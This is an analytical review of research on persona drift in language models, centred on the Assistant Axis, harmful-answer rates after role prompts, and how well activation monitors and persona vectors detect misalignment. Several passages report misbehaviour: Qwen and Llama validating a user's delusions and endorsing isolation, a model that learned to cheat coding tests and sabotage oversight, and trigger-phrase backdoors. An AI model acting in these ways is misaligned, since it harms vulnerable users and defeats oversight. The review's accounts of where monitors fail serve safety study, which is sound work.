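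Ko and Geiping also calculated a separation score for each model. They took the average squared distance between the model's final answers and those of its nearest neighbor, and divided it by the model's own spread. All eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08, and the researchers treated any score above 1 as a sign of separation. However, this score can't be below 1. If *W* is the average squared distance of a model's final answers from their center μ, the score for model A against its neighbor B is

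1 + (*W*_B + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²) / *W*_A

Two models with equal spread would score 2 even if their answers overlapped completely. The repeated debates are better evidence for the attractors than these scores.

When different models debated, each usually moved toward the area where its partner tended to end up. Across 17 pairings, the gap between their final answers was on average 23.6% smaller than when each model debated a copy of itself. On a scale from 0 (the model ended where it would with a copy of itself) to 1 (it moved all the way to its partner's area), Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67, though nano's only listed partner was GPT-4o mini. Haiku also talked about the conversation itself more than the other models did, and its partners started doing the same.

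This resembles the finding that pushing a model to reflect on itself lowers its projection. But a model could settle into its own recognizable way of ending every debate without leaving the assistant persona.

The best-known attractor of this kind, which Anthropic called the "spiritual bliss" attractor, is closer to a change of character. According to Ko and Geiping, Anthropic reported in 2025 that more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with very few words. In *Claude Finds God*, an Asterisk interview with Anthropic researchers, one researcher calls this the default outcome, particularly for Opus, unless a prompt steers the conversation elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that Claude has a slight bias toward such subjects, which grows when copies talk to each other.

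Anthropic kept using the two-copy conversation to test later models. Korpman's post on the forum LessWrong, *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?* (November 2026), compared it with a monologue by a single copy. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5% for spiritual behavior in the two-copy conversation and 98% in the monologue. The monologue score fell to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 and 3.5% for Opus 4.8, but other kinds of monologue, including one with a menu of topics, could still bring out the behavior in later models.

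If these numbers are accurate, Claude doesn't need a partner to end up in this state. That weakens the idea that two copies amplify each other, though a model in a monologue is still responding to its own earlier text. The post has one author, and like the debate experiment it measures text, not activations. Lu and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma wrote mystical prose when steered very far from the assistant, but a similar style in Claude doesn't show that its activations moved similarly.

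The comparison still shows the risk of testing in only one format. A developer who ran only the two-copy test on Opus 4.5 would have concluded that the behavior was almost gone. Similarly, a model that stays in the assistant range in one format of coding conversation might leave it in another.

### How much depends on the simulated users

In the four-domain experiment, a language model also played the human. If models pick up each other's habits, as Ko and Geiping found, some of the movement could come from the simulated user's style rather than the subject of the conversation. Using three different simulated users guards against the quirks of any one of them, but not against habits they share, such as writing fluent, literary messages. For example, the line about the taste of the air sounds more like a language model instructed to discuss AI than a typical customer.

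The downward trend over a conversation is especially vulnerable to this problem. If an answer's position depends mostly on the latest message, then a falling projection means that the messages were changing, and simulated users wrote them. A model instructed to discuss an emotional problem may reveal a little more each turn because it has no other task, whereas a real person might change the subject or leave. The difference between domains is less vulnerable, because real people send both coding questions and confessions. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations probably aren't fully realistic, and say that a study with human users would help confirm their results, especially the trend toward drift.

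The experiment also doesn't measure how common drift is among real users. The researchers chose 100 conversations for each of the four domains, but a chatbot used mostly for office work would have far fewer conversations about grief or machine consciousness. The 100 conversations in each domain came from only five user profiles.

Existing chat logs could fill part of this gap without a new study of volunteers. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Lu and colleagues used as a source of ordinary replies to check their persona space, contains conversations between real people and chatbots. Researchers could run the longer ones through an open-weight model and record the projection at each turn. A different model would have written many of the replies, but the measurement might still work, because the base version of Gemma produced nearly the same persona space from text it hadn't written. Researchers could then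 estimate how often ordinary conversations reach the low projections seen in the simulated therapy and philosophy chats, and whether the projections usually rise again.

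## Whether distance from the assistant predicts harmful answers

Therapy-like and philosophical conversations lower a model's projection on the Assistant Axis, but this matters for safety only if harmful answers tend to follow. Lu and colleagues tested this using more than a million two-turn conversations per model. They also described three longer conversations in which a model's replies could have seriously hurt a real user.

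### The two-turn test

In the first turn, the researchers used a system prompt to assign the model one of the 275 roles from the map of persona space, and the user asked a question unrelated to the role. Ten questions per role gave 2,750 different first turns. The roles ranged from close to the default assistant (reviewer) to far from it (leviathan). The researchers averaged the projection over each first answer.

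In the second turn, the user asked a harmful question, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The researchers continued every first turn with 440 of these questions, one at a time, so each model gave 2,750 × 440 = 1,210,000 second answers. A judge model labeled the answers, and a first turn's harmful response rate was the share of its 440 second answers labeled harmful.

Each first turn then had a projection and a harm rate. Lu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 between distance from the assistant and harm, presumably with one value for each model. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear fit on distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variance in harm rates. The rest depends on other things, such as what kind of character the model is playing.

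The correlation of 0.39 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The ten first turns for each role resemble one another, so the effective sample is closer to 275 than to 2,750, but a correlation this large would be clear even with 275 data points. The researchers also built the axis without any information about harm, so the result isn't circular.

However, the correlation is for rates, and a developer has to deal with one answer at a time. Averaging over 440 questions removes most of the variation that comes from the question itself. If *r* is the correlation with the rates, σ is the standard deviation of the rates and *p* is their average, the correlation with single answers is

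*r* × σ / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Suppose *r* is 0.45 and the harm rates average 10%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The correlation with single answers would then be 0.45 × 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.15, and distance would account for only about 2% of the variation in whether an answer is harmful. The actual figure depends on how much the rates vary, but it must be lower than the 15% to 27% of variation that distance accounts for in the rates.

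The judge's instructions also affect what the test measures. The judge must reserve the top grades for answers that a person could use to cause harm without much further work, choose a lower grade when in doubt, and ignore disclaimers, such as a claim that the information is for education only. By this standard, a model that adopts a demon persona and insults the user would probably be graded harmless if it gave no usable information, as would one that adopts a leviathan persona and answers a question about ransomware with a poem about the deep.

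Many of the questions are also less harmful than their categories suggest. They come from a jailbreak dataset in which each question was originally paired with a villain. One question in the revenge porn category asks how the model maintains its collection "effectively and discreetly", and one paired with a tax evader asks about reducing overhead costs. An ordinary assistant could answer these harmlessly, with advice on storing stamps or negotiating with suppliers. Some of the difference in harm rates may therefore come from how a character interprets an ambiguous question, rather than how willing it is to help with an obviously harmful one.

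### Rarely harmful near the assistant, sometimes harmful far away

Lu and colleagues report that first turns near the assistant end of the axis very rarely led to harmful answers, while distant first turns varied much more in how often they did. Anthropic writes in its summary that some distant personas complied with harmful requests at substantial rates, but others didn't.

A correlation describes this pattern poorly because it assumes a straight line. Suppose 100 roles near the assistant all had a harm rate of 2%, while of 100 distant roles, 60 had a rate of 2% and 40 had a rate of 42%. These invented numbers give a correlation of 0.5, which is within the range of the real results. We could predict the harm rate of a role near the assistant, but a distant role's rate could be either 2% or 42%.

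Roles at similar distances from the assistant can differ in how often they lead to harmful answers. The angel's prompt describes a celestial guardian of pure benevolence, yet in Qwen the angel is about as far from the assistant as the demon is. The projection alone therefore can't distinguish the two roles, although the demon led to harmful answers more often.

Other dimensions of persona space may better separate harmless characters from harmful ones. Qwen's third component has the caregiver, counselor and healer at one end and the hacker, spy, saboteur and smuggler at the other. Lu and colleagues tentatively interpret it as running from empathetic to blunt, and they didn't test whether it predicts harm. But a monitor that also used this component, or a direction for a specific trait such as evil, might not flag a harmless character such as an angel.

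The passport question in the insider-trading conversation is an exception to the low harm rate near the assistant. That conversation started with a jailbreak, while most of the 275 roles aren't meant to extract harmful answers. A high projection may be much less reassuring after a deliberate attack than after an ordinary role prompt.

### What the role prompt contributes

The demon's system prompt could cause both the distance and the harm. Telling the model to be a demon lowers the projection because demons aren't much like assistants, and it makes harmful answers more likely because demons are supposed to do harm. The prompt is also still in the conversation when the harmful question arrives. If this were the full explanation, the projection would only be an indirect way of reading the prompt, and a developer who can see the prompt already has a good reason to be careful.

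Benevolent characters provide a better test of whether distance itself matters. Without any persona prompt, the three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the dataset's questions. If angels, healers and kindly ghosts gave them clearly more often, their prompts would be unlikely to explain the increase, since nothing in them calls for harm. That would suggest that leaving the assistant persona weakens a model's refusals whatever character it adopts. Lu and colleagues suggest something close to this when they write that leaving the persona "opens up the possibility" of harmful traits. But the comparison between the angel and the demon doesn't establish this, because it shows only that the demon is worse.

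Each role in the two-turn test has ten first turns with different questions, so one could also check within each role whether less assistant-like first answers were followed by more harm. If this were true for the demon, for example, the role prompt couldn't explain the difference, because it would be the same throughout. Lu and colleagues don't report this analysis. Their steering experiments are more direct evidence on causation, because they leave the prompt unchanged.

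### From a correlation to an alarm

A developer using the projection would probably set a threshold and raise an alarm whenever a conversation fell below it. The following numbers are invented to illustrate what a moderate relationship would mean in practice.

| | Turned harmful | Stayed harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| No alarm | 16 | 784 | 800 |
| Total | 76 | 924 | 1,000 |

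The alarm catches 60 of the 76 harmful conversations (79%). Harm is 15 times as common after an alarm (30%) as without one (2%). But 140 of the 200 alarms are false, and these affect about 15% of harmless conversations. The correlation between alarm and harm in this table is 0.42, so a correlation within the range that Lu and colleagues found can occur even when 70% of alarms are false.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the alarm does. If it ended the conversation, 140 people would lose a harmless chat, and many of them might already be upset. If it instead sent the conversation to a slower, more accurate check, such as a judge model that reads the full transcript, the developer would need to run that check on 200 conversations instead of 1,000. This second use fits the two-turn test, where the projection was better at identifying conversations that were probably fine than at picking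 out dangerous ones. But 16 of the 76 harmful conversations would still be missed, however good the second check was, because they would never be sent to it.

Alarms with much better overall scores have the same problem. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) evaluates monitors for language-model agents using AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On one test, a monitor that combined activations with externally observable information reached 0.957. But it caught only 64% of the bad cases when the threshold had to keep false alarms within 5%, and 74% when the limit was 10%. The researchers had required at least 80% at both limits.

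Lu and colleagues don't report how many harmful answers a particular threshold on the Assistant Axis would catch, or how many false alarms it would raise. They reasonably propose the projection as a real-time signal that could complement tests of behavior, but the two-turn test doesn't show how well it would work.

### Warning ahead and detecting at the same time

The projection for a turn is an average over the tokens of the reply, so the projection for a harmful reply comes from the harmful text itself. A low projection on that turn detects the harmful reply but doesn't predict it. To predict a harmful reply, a low projection has to come from an earlier turn.

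Detection can still be useful. A developer could hold back each reply until it is complete, check the projection, and replace the reply if necessary. But many chatbots display text as they write it, so the user would already have seen much of the reply. A developer willing to wait for the full reply could also just have a judge model read it.

The two-turn test checks whether the projection can predict harm in advance, because it measures the projection on the first answer and harm on the second. But the role prompt stays in place for both turns, which makes the prediction easier. In an ordinary conversation, the latest user message largely determines where the next answer falls on the axis. If a user moves suddenly from a spreadsheet to a dangerous request, the projection of the previous answer may be normal. Early warning is most plausible when the user's messages become riskier gradually.

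*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) draws on medicine to discuss how to evaluate this kind of alarm. It cites Yang and colleagues, who argue that clinical warning systems should be compared with an independently determined onset time. The evaluation then classes each alarm as before, around or after the onset, and includes the false alarms at the threshold people would use in practice. For a chatbot, someone would mark the first harmful reply in a transcript without seeing the projections.

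*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a model becomes broadly misaligned while it is being trained on narrow harmful data. The researchers compared when their monitor predicted a misalignment rate above 6% with when the rate actually crossed 6%. Both events occurred in 24 of the 36 training runs set aside for testing. The prediction came before the crossing in 4 of these, at the crossing in 16 and after it in 4, so the median warning time was zero.

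The same experiment also shows that standard scoring can count useful early warnings as mistakes. The monitor raised five false alarms, a rate of 2%, all in runs that later crossed the threshold. The results show that a monitor can be accurate and still give almost no time to act. But they come from training runs rather than chats, so we can't use them to estimate how early the Assistant Axis would give a warning.

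### Three conversations that went wrong

Lu and colleagues tracked the projection through three longer conversations in which a person or another language model played a vulnerable user, so no real user was at risk.

In the first conversation, the user talked with Qwen about AI consciousness and came to believe that they were developing a new theory of it. Qwen hedged at first, but the user insisted that something more was going on, and Qwen's projection fell as this continued. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen replied that the user wasn't losing touch with reality. It later called the user a pioneer and dismissed a relative's concern.

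Here, the projection seems to have fallen before the worst replies. By the time Qwen told the user not to doubt themselves, it had already moved far from the assistant persona, so an alarm could have gone off before that reply. But it's hard to say when the harm began. Earlier, while still hedging, Qwen had said it was "not just pattern matching", which could encourage someone who already believed they had found a conscious machine. If we count that reply as the first harmful one, the drop in projection would have given little warning.

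In the second conversation, also with Qwen, the user was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience, and Qwen presented itself as someone who would always listen without judgment. When the user considered going off-grid, Qwen supported the idea. When the user said they would never talk to anyone else again, Qwen promised to stay with them forever and didn't encourage them to contact other people. It also missed what may have been an allusion to suicide.

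In this case, Lu and colleagues describe the drift and the harmful behavior happening together. The projection fell slowly while Qwen reinforced the user's isolation, so there is no clear point at which an alarm would have preceded the harm. The replies also became harmful gradually, since a promise to listen that is kind in the first message becomes dangerous once the user has decided to give up every other relationship.

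In the third conversation, the user became attached to Llama, which at first said its purpose was to provide assistance. It later claimed to have a special relationship with the user and, according to Anthropic, gradually took on the role of a romantic companion. Near the end, the user said they no longer wanted to talk to anyone else and wanted to leave the world behind. Llama endorsed this and failed to treat it as a mental health emergency.

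The projection had been declining slowly for some time before that reply, so it could have served as a warning of the most serious failure. It fell at the same time as the earlier, milder problem, Llama's claim to a special relationship. Whether an alarm would have gone off in time depends on the threshold, and the researchers didn't set one for these conversations.

Three selected conversations aren't enough to estimate how often drift ends in harmful replies. We would also need the conversations in which a distressed user lowered the projection and the model still responded well. Lu and colleagues don't report how many of their simulated therapy conversations contained harmful replies. If almost none did, an alarm based on the projection would mostly interrupt people who were getting reasonable support.

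### A rival account from companion apps

A model could also produce these three transcripts without changing character. If it always agrees with the user, its replies will become more harmful as the user's messages become more dangerous. The projection might fall at the same time because emotional messages lower it.

The best evidence for this account comes from *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026), which studied Replika, an app that offers users an artificial friend or romantic partner. A language model played nine users who had depression, an anxiety disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, or who belonged to the misogynistic "incel" community. A clinical psychologist reviewed their descriptions. Each simulated user had 40 ordinary exchanges with Replika, then went through a series of risky scenarios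 of up to 15 turns each.

This gave 1,674 exchanges, which GPT-5 labeled. It classified 90.9% of Replika's replies as supporting or mirroring the user, and 15.2% of all replies as harmful. Harm depended heavily on what the user had just said:

| The user's message contained | Share of Replika's replies that were harmful |
|---|---|
| An intention to do something risky | 65.8% |
| An admission of risky behavior or distress | 21.4% |
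| A harmful belief | 13.6% |
| Constructive talk | 5.6% |
| Neutral information | 3.6% |

The last two rates follow from the study's detailed counts. Of the 193 replies to statements of risky intent, 127 were harmful, or 65.8%. Juneja and Lomidze describe this figure as the share of harmful replies that followed such statements, but that share is roughly half.

A user with an eating disorder felt guilty about a meal and planned not to eat the next day, and Replika promised to support the plan. It told another user, who was depressed and withdrawing from other people, that they didn't need anyone else. Qwen told its isolated user something very similar. The same supportive reply would have been harmless if the first user had planned to go for a walk. Only 1 of the 79 replies in which Replika changed the subject or set a boundary was harmful.

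Replika did better when the danger was explicit. None of its replies were harmful when a depressed user said that others would be better off without them, compared with 46.9% in the withdrawal scenario. Each figure comes from a small number of replies, but the contrast fits the Llama transcript, in which the user talked about leaving the world behind and didn't mention suicide directly. A model may detect the standard signs of a crisis and still agree with a user who expresses the same thing less directly.

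In this dataset, the user's message alone would have predicted harmful replies fairly well. Flagging every statement of risky intent would have produced 193 flags, about two-thirds of them correct, and caught about half of the harmful replies. It would also have flagged just under 5% of the harmless exchanges. These figures would be worse in normal use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to be risky. But this method doesn't require access to the model's activations, and it works before the model starts its reply.

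The labels make the connection look somewhat stronger than it is, because GPT-5 judged each reply in light of the user's previous message, which therefore partly determined whether the reply counted as harmful. GPT-5's safety labels agreed with human labels in 86.8% of 250 exchanges. The pattern also appeared on another companion app, Character.ai, where 35.7% of all replies and 60.3% of supportive replies to statements of risky intent were harmful.

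Juneja and Lomidze didn't measure activations, so their results can't show whether Replika drifted. Replika also has a different default character from Qwen or Llama. It is supposed to be an affectionate companion, and the researchers set it to act as a boyfriend or girlfriend. When it promises to be all that a lonely user needs, it may be fully in character. The problem would then be how the persona was designed, and keeping the model closer to its default wouldn't fix it.

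Constant agreement doesn't fully explain the three transcripts. At first, Qwen resisted the claim that it was conscious and Llama described itself as a tool for assistance, but both later gave up this caution. Their own behavior changed along with the users' messages. When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversations with the same user messages but used activation capping to keep the projection up, the models responded more safely, so the messages alone didn't make the harmful replies inevitable. Both accounts are probably partly right, in that the user's messages create the danger and the model's state affects how it responds.

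One could test whether the earlier drift contributed to the response by sending the user's most dangerous message to Qwen in a new conversation, with only enough background for it to make sense. If Qwen supported the plan just as readily, the drift would have contributed little. If it urged the user to talk to someone, the earlier conversation must have mattered, but this wouldn't show that the projection captured the relevant part of it.

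Other research suggests that the user's messages are a useful signal. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that, in simulated chats with users who had previously expressed delusion-related ideas, such language increased over the conversation. The increase was much smaller when the model's replies took into account a score for how delusional the user's current language was, a method that doesn't require measuring the model's distance from any persona.

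Activations may still carry information that the visible text doesn't. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tested monitors on 762 requests unlike those the monitors had seen before. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, observable information alone caught 62.3% of the bad cases, and adding activations raised this to 70.7%. With a limit of 10%, the gain was only about three percentage points. Lu and colleagues didn't make this comparison for the Assistant Axis, so we don't know whether the projection would improve on an alarm based only on what the user has written.

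## Distance from the assistant compared with movement toward a harmful character

The Assistant Axis can't separate the angel character from the demon character in Qwen, but a direction for a specific bad trait might. Researchers use such directions to measure how far a model has moved toward, for example, an evil or sycophantic character, rather than how far it has moved from the assistant.

Most tests of these directions involve emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data starts to behave badly in general. Researchers need models they know to be harmful to check a predictor, and emergent misalignment provides them.

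### Persona vectors as monitors

A persona vector is a direction for one character trait. Lu and colleagues built 240 of them using a method that Chen and colleagues had published in 2025. To build a vector for evil, researchers have a language model write pairs of system prompts, one encouraging evil answers and one discouraging them. The model under study answers questions under both prompts, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 (no sign of the trait) to 100. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) dropped incoherent answers and put those that scored at least 50 in a positive set and the rest in a negative set. As with the Assistant Axis, the vector is the difference between the two sets' average activations, and an answer is measured by the projection of its activations onto the vector. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used such projections for models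 playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games.

The two methods can produce similar directions. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applied the persona-vector method to the assistant itself, contrasting it with five roles very unlike an assistant. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.831 with the published Assistant Axis.

The score tracks some traits better than others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used a language model to write system prompts that called for each trait at five levels of strength, with five prompts per level. The requested level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variance in the scores for five traits, including toxicity. It accounted for 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 34% for hallucination. These figures compare the scores with the prompts, and a model doesn't always follow its prompt.

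The weaker result for sycophancy is a concern because in the three conversations that went wrong, the model agreed with a user who needed some pushback. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) tested whether a sycophancy direction could distinguish answers centered on pushback from answers with none. Its AUROC was 0.57, barely better than guessing. In the same study, the evil score of a model variant apparently trained on human answers rose by 1.5 standard deviations, while its impolite and humorous scores rose by 2.4 and 1.6. The variant had probably become blunter rather than more malicious, so a monitor for evil could have raised a false alarm.

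*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* reports a harder test of an evil persona vector. The researchers saved 468 copies of four open-weight models at various points during fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small dataset. Of these copies, 217 gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time. The researchers calibrated several monitors on other training runs, then checked how well each one identified those 217 copies.

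| What the monitor measured | Dangerous copies missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement along an evil persona vector | 8 of 217 | 64 of 251 | 0.939 |
| Total movement of the activations, in any direction | 52 of 217 | 5 of 251 | 0.959 |
| Movement along seven trait directions | 4 of 217 | 5 of 251 | 0.989 |

The evil vector missed few dangerous copies but raised many false alarms, and total movement did the reverse. Their AUROCs are close, so much of this difference probably comes from the choice of threshold.

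The seven traits did better than either. They were honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence, a mix of traits a developer would want in an assistant and traits it would want to keep out. Using more directions was not enough by itself, because seven directions for neutral qualities such as formality and humor missed 36.9% of the dangerous copies.

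A further experiment shows why distance alone can mislead. The researchers took dangerous advice about extreme sports, wrote a harmless answer to each of the same questions, and fine-tuned models on either the dangerous or the harmless answers. In Llama, the harmless training moved the model 72% as far as the dangerous training did, but the seven-trait monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment. Distance here is how far training moved the model from its starting point, so the result doesn't apply directly to the Assistant Axis or to conversations.

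### OpenAI's toxic persona feature

A persona vector starts with a chosen trait. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, started with misbehaving models and looked for what had changed inside them. They worked at OpenAI, so they could study the activations of GPT-4o, a commercial model. After they fine-tuned it on incorrect car advice, it responded to a user's request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

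The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activations of a middle layer. They ran GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions on 44 questions likely to bring out misaligned answers, and ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had increased their activation. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

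Wang and colleagues named the strongest of the ten features the "toxic persona" feature. In web text, it was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It was also active on jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the types of training data they examined. This result is partly circular, because they had chosen the feature for its behavior in some of the same misaligned models.

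The toxic persona feature could also reveal a problem that ordinary tests missed. When 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already substantially more active, although the models still scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. But each mixture produced a separate model, so this result does not establish that the feature gives a warning before a particular model misbehaves. In another experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also scored 0% on the main test, but the feature was more active in it, and other tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight.

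No single feature produced every kind of misbehavior. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal actions but didn't make it less accurate. Steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire reduced its accuracy.

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, comes closest to comparing the two kinds of predictor side by side. It examined the features whose activation had fallen most in the misaligned models. The feature with the largest drop, which OpenAI called the "assistant persona" feature, was most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Steering toward it made answers clear, neutral and practical, and restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested.

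Turning down many of the features that best restored good behavior did little to make the original GPT-4o misaligned. The misaligned persona features, however, could both cause misalignment and reverse it. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned features as drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it. This fits the two-turn test, where answers near the assistant persona were rarely harmful and distant ones varied widely in how harmful they were. Leaving the assistant persona may remove a safeguard, and the model's behavior would then depend on the character that replaces it.

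In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Harmful fine-tuning increased features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and reduced features for refusal, crisis response and assistant identity. Of the 126 features they picked by hand, 25 caused misalignment when used for steering. In three of the models, they compared the hand-picked features with 50 random ones per model from the same pool. Each feature's highest coherent misalignment rate averaged 2.2% to 4.6% for the hand-picked features and at most 0.2% for the random ones.

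Vetter and colleagues also found that how much a feature had increased did not predict how strongly it caused misalignment. A monitor that tracks the features with the largest increases could therefore be tracking the wrong ones.

### A persona subspace that exists before the harmful training

OpenAI needed misaligned models to find its feature. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for a similar structure in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning on harmful data. A subspace is the set of activations that can be made by combining a few directions.

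The model first wrote an answer under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then ran the model over the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference had to come from the description of the speaker. This method removes the differences in writing style that remain in the Assistant Axis.

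He did this in four unrelated domains, including code and sports, and kept the four main directions from each. The overlap between domains averaged 0.513, on a scale where 1 means identical subspaces, compared with 0.00078 for random subspaces. He also built a subspace for writing style, and about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside it.

To test whether misalignment depends on this subspace, Nadaf removed it from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning. If *u*₁ to *u*ₖ are its directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the operation is

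*h*′ = *h* − Σ ⟨*h*, *u*ᵢ⟩ *u*ᵢ

Removing the subspace lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace with the same number of directions lowered it only to 27.5%. In the opposite test, adding the subspace to the original model's activations raised the rate as the dose increased, up to 45.4%. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment at any dose.

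These effects are large and the controls are sensible, but a random subspace probably carries much less of the model's normal activity than one chosen for its meaning, and Nadaf did not run a control matched for activity. The model also stopped giving the bad advice in its training data, so removing the subspace may have taken away its ability to represent a bad character. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was writing, just 36% of the misalignment disappeared.

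The subspace overlaps with the assistant direction, at an average cosine of 0.565. Nadaf therefore repeated the experiment, removing only the part of the subspace orthogonal to the assistant direction, and misalignment again fell to 0.0%. At least in this model, something that matters for misalignment is orthogonal to the assistant direction, so a projection onto that direction can't measure it. He did not use the subspace to predict individual answers, so we don't know how well it would work as a monitor.

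### When all of a model's characters blur

Both kinds of predictor assume that a model's characters stay distinct, so that a direction keeps its meaning. Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful training can make the characters less distinct as well as make the assistant more harmful. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models on insecure code, and trained matched versions on secure code. Each model then played 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and answered 30 questions about morality ten times per character.

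The characters gave more extreme answers after the insecure training. GPT-4o chose either end of the scale 73% of the time, compared with 19% before fine-tuning and 48% after the secure training. Characters also contradicted themselves more often when asked the same question again. A measure of consistency fell by 75% on average after insecure training and by 60% after secure training, so fine-tuning itself caused most of that drop.

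In one of the Qwen models, they also measured how many directions separate the characters' activations. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, the participation ratio is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Suppose four characters lie at (2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2). The variance along each of the two directions is 4, so the ratio is 8²/32 = 2. If every character's second coordinate becomes 0, the ratio falls to 4²/16 = 1, because the characters now differ along only one direction.

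At Qwen's final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after insecure training, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after secure training. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two drops was only about half a percentage point. This is modest evidence from one training run per condition, and both fine-tuned models often gave incoherent answers to open-ended questions.

If the blurring is real, both predictors could fail to detect it. In the example, the four characters average (0, 0) before and after, so the average has not moved away from the assistant or toward a villain. Costa and Vicente also asked the original models to play toxic characters, which lowered the models' ratings for care and fairness. Those ratings stayed high in the insecurely trained models, so a monitor for a toxic character might not detect this kind of damage, although Costa and Vicente did not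 test one.

### What each predictor would miss

Finding the Assistant Axis requires less knowledge of what might go wrong than finding a persona vector or OpenAI's toxic persona feature. Lu and colleagues needed default answers and a large cast of characters, but no list of harms. To find a persona vector, researchers must first name the trait. The method behind the toxic persona feature relied on a test that already revealed the misbehavior. Without that test, Wang and colleagues could still find the feature among the top 100, but they could not show which of the 100 mattered.

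Any of these measures still needs examples of harm to set a useful threshold. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* reports that the share of dangerous copies its seven-trait monitor missed rose to 68% when one important source of dangerous examples was left out of calibration.

The Assistant Axis misses harm that a model does while fully in character as an assistant, and it flags harmless characters such as the angel. A vector for evil should not flag the angel, but it might flag a harmless villain in a story the user requested.

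A named trait can also cover less than its name suggests. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted the text produced by an "evil" persona into four kinds of evil. Two of these, harm in the name of ideals and attacks in response to a challenge, were rare. Emotional validation was rare in the sycophantic persona's text. This gap is serious for a monitor meant to protect lonely or distressed users, because Qwen and Llama failed those users by being warm and supportive, not malicious. I expect an evil vector to miss those conversations and the Assistant Axis to catch more of them.

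*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) shows how someone checking for misalignment could look for the wrong trait. It compared two ways of training seven false facts into a Qwen model and measured the training data along eight persona directions. Sycophancy was the only trait that was higher in the same dataset for all seven facts. Evil and callousness, which are more obvious traits to check, were lower in that dataset.

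Either measure can miss a harmful character if it is taken at the wrong time. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models to behave maliciously only when a short trigger phrase preceded the user's message. Without the trigger, the malicious trait stayed near its normal level. A developer who checked such a model once on ordinary questions would probably find nothing with either measure, so monitoring has to continue while people use the model.

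No published study appears to have tested both predictors of harm on the same conversations. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* applied seven trait directions and the Assistant Axis to the same answers, but not to predict harm. OpenAI compared both kinds of feature in the same models, but across training runs rather than within conversations.

The missing test would need little new data, because Lu and colleagues already have the harm rates from their two-turn test and built trait vectors in the same models. One could project each first answer onto both the Assistant Axis and a vector for evil, then check whether the two scores together predict the harm rate better than either alone. Characters at the same distance from the assistant, such as the angel and the demon, would be the most informative cases.

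## Steering toward the assistant and its effect on persona-based jailbreaks

To find out whether a model's position on the Assistant Axis affects its answers, researchers have to change the activations directly, keep the prompt the same, and see whether the answers change. A predictor can't show this effect, even if it can tell an angel persona from a demon persona. Lu and colleagues ran this test with steering, checking first whether it changed who a model claimed to be and then whether it made jailbreaks less effective.

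### How far to push

The researchers added a multiple of the axis to the activations at one middle layer. They did this at every token position, so the change could affect how the model processed the prompt as well as what it wrote. If *v* is the axis scaled to length one and *N* is the average length of the activations at that layer, the operation is

*h*′ = *h* + α*N**v*

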